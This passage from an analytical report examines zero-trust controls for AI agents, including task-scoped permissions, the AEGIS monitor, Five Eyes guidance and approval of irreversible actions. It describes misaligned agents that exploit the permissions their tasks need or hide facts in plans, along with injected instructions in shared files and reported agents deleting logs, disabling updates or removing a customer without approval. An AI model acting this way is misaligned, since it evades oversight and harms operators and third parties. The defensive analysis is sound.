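Versioned policies make changes easier to reverse because each change creates a numbered version, with a record of who made it and why, and operators can restore an earlier one. Agentic-ZTA's data access policy agent is supposed to simulate its policies before publishing them in signed, versioned bundles. But the signature proves only that the agent published the bundle, and the change record is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. Restoring an old policy also doesn't undo the effects of the new one. If the access agent opens the personnel database at 02:00 and someone notices at 08:00, operators can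 quickly restore the old policy, but they can't recover records that were copied in the meantime.

Human approval can prevent such a change if it is required before the new policy takes effect. Software outside the agent would compare the two versions and list every combination of subject, action and resource that the new one allows and the old one didn't. Unless the list is empty, a person would have to approve the change. The comparison must include thresholds and device records, and the approver should see the full list, not the agent's summary.

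Suppose the access agent makes 200 changes a day and 10 of them widen access. At five minutes each, reviewing those 10 takes 50 minutes, whereas reviewing all 200 would take nearly 17 hours. Reviewing only the 10 is manageable, but the approver has to be available and alert at night. Bradley expects attackers to exploit exhausted people more and more, and a tired approver is an obvious target.

The fourth option is to apply the fixed rules first and let the agent refuse requests they allow, but never approve requests they refuse. On Roy and colleagues' 160 requests, this would have produced no wrongful access, because the rules alone made no errors. The agent's only effect would have been to wrongly refuse five legitimate requests. The arrangement is worthwhile if the agent catches attacks that the rules miss.

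Tightening is also harder to define than it sounds, because a restriction on one agent can let another request through. In the drone example, the data access policy agent's low score brought T down to 0.77. The formula counts only agents that respond, so if a restriction cut off that agent, T would rise to 1.0 and the drone's request would pass. The headquarters would therefore need a fixed minimum as well as a maximum, with a list of access that the agent making access decisions can't remove. The list should include the access that monitoring systems need and that administrators need to stop the agent.

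### The cost of a wrong refusal

An agent that can only tighten access can still do serious harm during an operation. Agentic-ZTA wrongly refused 6.25% of legitimate requests. If the planning agent needed all 12 databases for a plan and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal would be

1 − 0.9375^12 = 0.54

The errors may not be independent. When Roy and colleagues repeated one legitimate drone request in batches of up to 50, the system allowed it every time. If wrong refusals are just as consistent, repeating a wrongly refused request won't get it approved.

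The right threshold depends on the cost of both kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, G the cost of wrongly granting it and D the cost of wrongly denying it. Refusal has the lower expected cost when

p > D / (D + G)

If a wrong refusal would do nine times as much harm (D) as a wrong grant (G), the system should refuse only when p is above 0.9; if the ratio is reversed, it should refuse whenever p is above 0.1. Agentic-ZTA sets a threshold for each zone and raises it where data is more sensitive, so the threshold reflects G but not D. During an operation, the most sensitive data may also be the most urgently needed.

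In the earlier fuel example, the unit had enough fuel for 20 hours and the safe road took 14, leaving 6 to spare. If the access agent wrongly blocks the fuel database and headquarters can't plan the convoy without it, a block of more than 6 hours leaves the unit without fuel. Requiring human approval to widen access makes this worse, because restoring access counts as widening it. Agentic-ZTA responds to a refusal by revoking the device's certificate, which could add to the delay because the device needs a new one before it can connect.

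The headquarters could make the agent's restrictions expire after 30 minutes unless a person confirms them. Access would then return to the last policy that people had approved, and a wrong refusal would delay the convoy by half an hour. The agent must not be able to renew the restriction by itself, or it could keep the database closed indefinitely. But an intruder could also regain access if nobody had looked at the alert by then. For some systems, such as the one that releases orders, it would therefore be safer to keep the restriction until a person lifts it.

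## Permissions granted task by task

The planning agent holds its 14 permissions even when it has no work. The main proposal for constraining such an agent under zero trust is to replace these standing permissions with task-scoped ones. The agent starts with no access, receives what one task requires, and loses it when the task ends. Security agencies in five countries now recommend this, and two research projects have tested parts of it.

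### From a request to an expired token

Suppose an officer asks the planning agent at 09:00 for a plan to refuel one unit. A task-scoped system could handle the request like this:

1. The agent proves its identity with its own certificate instead of logging in as the officer.
2. The system works out what both the officer and the agent may do. She may read 9 of the agent's 12 databases and write to 1 of its 2, which leaves 10 of the 14 permissions.
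3. The system narrows these to what the plan needs, say 4 databases to read and 1 to write to. It issues a token for those 5 permissions that lasts 30 minutes and works only with the agent's private key.
4. Each time the agent uses the token, the gateway asks the policy decision point whether the permission still holds.
5. The token stops working when the agent finishes the plan, or at 09:30 at the latest.

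The check at each call matters when a task is cancelled early. If the officer cancels the task at 09:05 and the gateway checks only the expiry time, the agent can keep working for another 25 minutes.

Step 2 is delegation. The software company Red Hat contrasts it with impersonation, in which the agent takes on the user's whole identity, as Kiro reportedly did with its engineer's permissions. Under delegation,

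effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

where ∩ means whatever the two sets have in common. In Red Hat's demonstration, Bob has access to finance and administration documents, and a summarising agent has access to finance and engineering. When the agent works for Bob, it can open only finance documents and public ones. If it calls a second agent, the token records the whole chain, and the second agent gets only what everyone in the chain may access. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture also opposes impersonation. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said at an October event covered by MeriTalk (2026).

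Delegation is a good remedy for the confused deputy, because a clerk can't use the agent to reach anything the clerk isn't allowed to reach. It is less useful for an agent that works on its own initiative. Red Hat's system refuses any request from an agent with no user behind it, so it would block a planning agent that scans the databases overnight. The headquarters could name a duty officer as the agent's permanent user, but the agent would then have standing permissions again.

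If the agent draws up eight such plans a day, it holds 5 permissions for at most four hours in total, or 20 permission-hours. With standing permissions the figure is 14 × 24 = 336, so the reduction is about 94%. This helps against a thief or a planted instruction, which can exploit only the permissions valid at that moment. But a misaligned agent can wait for the permission it needs to write a bad fuel order, which it receives eight times a day.

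### Noyan's permission classifier

Step 3 is the difficult one because somebody has to decide which permissions the plan needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses a small language model to predict them from the task description. The agent receives a permission only if the model predicts it and the department's fixed limit includes it. Three hand-written rules then break up dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites.

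Noyan used 600 synthetic office tasks for an invented company with six departments, 500 to train the model and 100 to test it. Each task has a label listing the minimum permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. To measure exposure, Noyan gave the four riskiest permissions a weight of 3, eight others a weight of 2 and the remaining three a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31.

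| What limits the agent | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| The model alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limits and the model | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus the three rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% reduction is relative to an agent with every permission on the list, which is a weak baseline. Department limits, which are closer to what organisations already do, leave an average exposure of 22.35. Adding the model removes 78% of that, still a large improvement.

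The measure also counts every permission removed, including those that the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%.

The remaining exposure averages 4.85 per task. About 89% of it, roughly 4.3, comes from permissions the task needed, and the other 0.53 comes from unneeded permissions. A better model could not remove the larger part without stopping the work, and that is the part a misaligned agent would use.

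In 23 of the 100 tasks, the agent would have lacked at least one permission it needed, and would have had to ask for it or fail. Because the test was small, the true rate for similar tasks could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks need) of at least 0.90. No setting of the model met both conditions.

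Noyan compared the model with two alternatives. A simple statistical method based on word counts granted too few permissions in 43% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, granted too few in only 11% of tasks at its main setting, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same setting.

A quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants were for one permission, reading a database. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better model, because a single label covers both harmless and sensitive data. Finer permissions depend on data tagging, which the Pentagon has been slow to carry out.

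The three rules had no effect when applied after the model, because the model never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. When Noyan removed the model, the rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one permission of the pair. A system that waited until the agent tried to use the second permission would avoid blocking most of these tasks, but Noyan has not tested one.

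Noyan also argues that the model can stay small as agents become more capable, because it evaluates only the request, not the agent's behaviour. This is an advantage over most ways of supervising AI, as long as a person writes the request. If the planning agent divides a large job into smaller tasks and describes each one itself, it influences its own permissions. Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant excessive permissions if an attacker has tampered with the description.

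The experiment measured how much less an agent could reach with the system. That reduction probably prevents some harmful actions, but the experiment didn't measure how many, because all 600 tasks were legitimate and no agent carried them out.

### What AEGIS caught

Noyan's system sets an agent's permissions before the agent starts. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for shared supercomputers, monitors whether the agent keeps to its task once it is running. Li and colleagues write that checking who is asking, and in what context, is "necessary but insufficient" for AI agents, because a correctly authenticated agent can still stray from its task.

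The limits come from a profile of the task. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task description. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the result where security matters most, but they don't report how often the inferred profiles are right.

AEGIS was tested against four attacks, each run three times on one machine. In three of them, an outsider's instructions reached the agent through a shared data file, a temporary folder or a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data in a shared location for another to send out. AEGIS collected evidence once a second and caught every attack at the first check, about half a second after the attack began.

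For comparison, Li and colleagues ran simpler defences on recordings of the same attacks. A data loss prevention tool, a file auditing tool and a strict sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted area, each caught two of the four. Behaviour analytics applied to each agent separately caught none. Li and colleagues set up these comparisons themselves, so a specialist in any of the rival tools might have got better results from it.

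AEGIS detects a violation after it has happened and then limits further damage. Before detection, the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, more than the 32 bytes in a 256-bit cryptographic key. With the interval between checks shortened to a tenth of a second, AEGIS detected the attacks in about 50 milliseconds, but this took roughly ten times the processing and some secrets would still get out.

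AEGIS raised no false alarms, which suggests that it interferes little with useful work, but the test covered only 42 harmless actions, some of them close to the limits of their profiles. Zero alarms in 42 actions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, which would be unworkable for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. The design also depends on each machine having an uncompromised operating system kernel and on a job scheduler that no intruder controls.

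### Misuse within the task

Neither experiment tests an agent that misuses permissions its task needs. Noyan's experiment has no agent. In Li and colleagues' experiment, every attack broke a rule, for instance by opening a forbidden file or contacting an unapproved address. Li and colleagues state that an action within an overly permissive profile is not a violation.

In the refuelling plan, the planning agent needs to read the engineers' database and write the options paper, so a perfect version of Noyan's model would grant both permissions, and a perfect AEGIS profile would include both actions. If the agent then leaves the damaged bridge out of the paper, neither system has anything to detect.

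A direct test would give an agent a real task and a hidden harmful aim, then compare the harm it does under standing permissions and under task-scoped ones. Some hidden aims should need permissions beyond those the task requires and others should not, because task scoping would probably work well against the first kind and hardly affect the second. Noyan plans to use ControlArena, a software library for experiments on controlling untrusted AI. The library could support this comparison.

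### The Five Eyes guidance

CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents on 1 May, written with the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), mainly concerns agents built on language models. The six agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
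- **Design and configuration:** for example, an organisation checks permissions when the agent starts and never again.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in ways nobody intended, or deceives people.
- **Structure:** an error or a malicious instruction spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result.

Their recommendations include almost every step of the refuelling example. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity. Organisations should limit permissions to the resources, operations and time a job needs, replace long-lived secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete, and check each request at a central decision point. Organisations should also prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

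Delegation helps in one of the agencies' scenarios. An agent that installs software updates has broad permission to change files. An employee without administrator rights asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Under Red Hat's rule, the deletion would fail because the employee had no right to delete them.

Task scoping helps less in another of the agencies' examples, in which an agent that must maximize a server's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. If the agent's job includes managing updates, it needs the permission it misuses. For risks like this, the agencies recommend testing, monitoring and human approval, which goes further than SP 800-207 does.

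The agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This extends the "assume breach" principle to the agent itself.

The agencies' advice on sensitive work is stricter than anything in the Pentagon's zero-trust requirements. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". By that standard, nobody should deploy either the planning agent or the key agent yet. The NSA belongs to the same department that announced Agent Network eight weeks later, for uses that include targeting. The guidance doesn't bind the department, and the agencies acknowledge in their introduction that AI agents already support critical military work, but Agent Network doesn't seem low-risk or non-sensitive.

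The agencies cite little evidence that their long list of measures works. They admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents' security. They present the restriction to low-risk work as a precaution until practices and standards mature, which is reasonable given how little anyone has tested.

### NIST's open questions

NIST has not yet said how organisations should do any of this. In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This is the central difficulty for the planning agent. NIST also asks how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey its intent, and how to tie a person's approval to the action they approved.

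Delegation doesn't settle whether a user is allowed to see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. In cases like Garrett Lee's readiness example, the user may be entitled to see every source but not the combination.

NIST is considering existing standards for the technical parts. OAuth, the standard Drift's tokens used, could issue the permissions, and SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, could identify the agent making a request. NIST plans to build examples in its laboratory and publish a practice guide. It has limited the project to agents inside an organisation, where operators have more control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

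The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had published a summary of them but was still collecting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which has replaced "AI" in the project's name.)

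In a post based on the responses, NIST writes that many of the problems are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". This is true of stolen tokens and excessive permissions, much of which organisations could fix now, but less true of unpredictable work. A clerk's job description usually predicts fairly well which records the clerk will need, but a request to an agent may not predict which records the agent will need.

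### Translating tasks into permissions

Whatever standards NIST chooses, a person or a model still has to turn each task into a list of permissions. Suppose officers give the planning agent 40 tasks a day and need three minutes to write each list. They will spend two hours a day on the lists and sometimes forget a database. If a model as accurate as Noyan's writes the lists instead, about 9 of the 40 will be missing a permission, and the agent will have to ask for more access. Officers who see nine such requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, will probably start to approve them by habit. A misaligned agent could then request a permission that no task needs, and the officers might approve that too.

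Task scoping also works better when each task is narrow. It suits the key agent well, because renewing one laptop's certificate requires only one of the agent's 10,000 permissions. Ordinary software that tracks expiry dates could create each renewal task, so the agent would never choose the device. The agent could not revoke the certificates of the administrators' workstations unless someone gave it that task. It could issue a false certificate for the planning agent's server only when that server's renewal was due, about eight times a year if certificates lasted 47 days.

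A planning task can need much wider access. "Refuel this unit tonight" may need 4 databases, but "find the best way to supply the front for the next month" may need all 12. A task like "watch for problems" has no natural end, so there is no set time for its permissions to expire. The headquarters could make the agent renew its token every 30 minutes, but if software renews it automatically, the agent has standing permissions in practice. Agent Network's continuous scanning seems to be this kind of open-ended task.

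Officers could divide a wide task into narrow ones, but the results still have to be combined. An agent that keeps notes can read the threat reports in one task and use its notes to write orders in the next, without holding both permissions at once. Noyan suggests creating a new copy of the agent for each task and deleting it afterwards. This would prevent the agent from carrying notes between tasks, but it would also erase the planner's record of why it rejected a route the day before.

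Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions help only where someone has foreseen the danger. Noyan's 15 permissions form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, but the test used only three rules. AEGIS can raise an alarm when one agent reads a file that another has recently written, which is how it caught the two agents passing data. In a headquarters where agents exchange findings all day, that alarm would go off constantly. Parisel's untested least-autonomy theory might help people find dangerous combinations in advance.

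### Approving what nobody can undo

An agent can also do harm with a single step that it can't reverse. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate reissued its warnings after an AI assistant tampered with a gym's booking system to get its user into classes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant made bookings earlier than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, and that it couldn't undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved this. A customer presumably has no right to remove other customers, so a booking system that enforced this properly would have refused the removal, but the agent could also have asked its user first.

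The Five Eyes agencies recommend human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, which helps only if the agents don't share weaknesses.

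This is relevant to the dispute between Ajay Phogat and Rojas. Phogat wants a human always in the loop. Rojas doubts that agencies have the staff for that and would rather let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Neither gives figures in MeriTalk's account.

Rojas's position is more practical if the alternative is for people to approve every action. Suppose a headquarters' agents take 10,000 actions a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 1% of the actions are irreversible, one person can review those in five hours. Phogat's position is therefore workable if it means a person approves the irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, for which a report would come too late. Rojas's reports are enough for actions that someone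 can undo after reading them.

Organisations can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. A database can keep deleted records for a week, and an ordering system can hold a fuel order for an hour. A person or a monitoring program can then restore the records or cancel the order, so fewer actions need approval in advance. However, a unit that is running out of fuel may not be able to wait an hour, and a delay does not help once someone has received leaked data.

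There should also be a way to stop the agent between approvals. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions live monitoring and mechanisms to halt an agent, and Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal told the October event that the employees responsible for an agent need a kill switch. Cancelling a task-scoped agent's current token does much to stop it, provided that the gateway checks every call and the agent can't obtain a new token by itself.

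Approval is least useful when the harm comes from information. The planning agent can correct its options paper at any time, so a rule requiring review only of irreversible actions would not cover the paper. The irreversible step is sending the convoy, which the officer already approves. A second approver who had read only the same paper would not have learned about the missing bridge.
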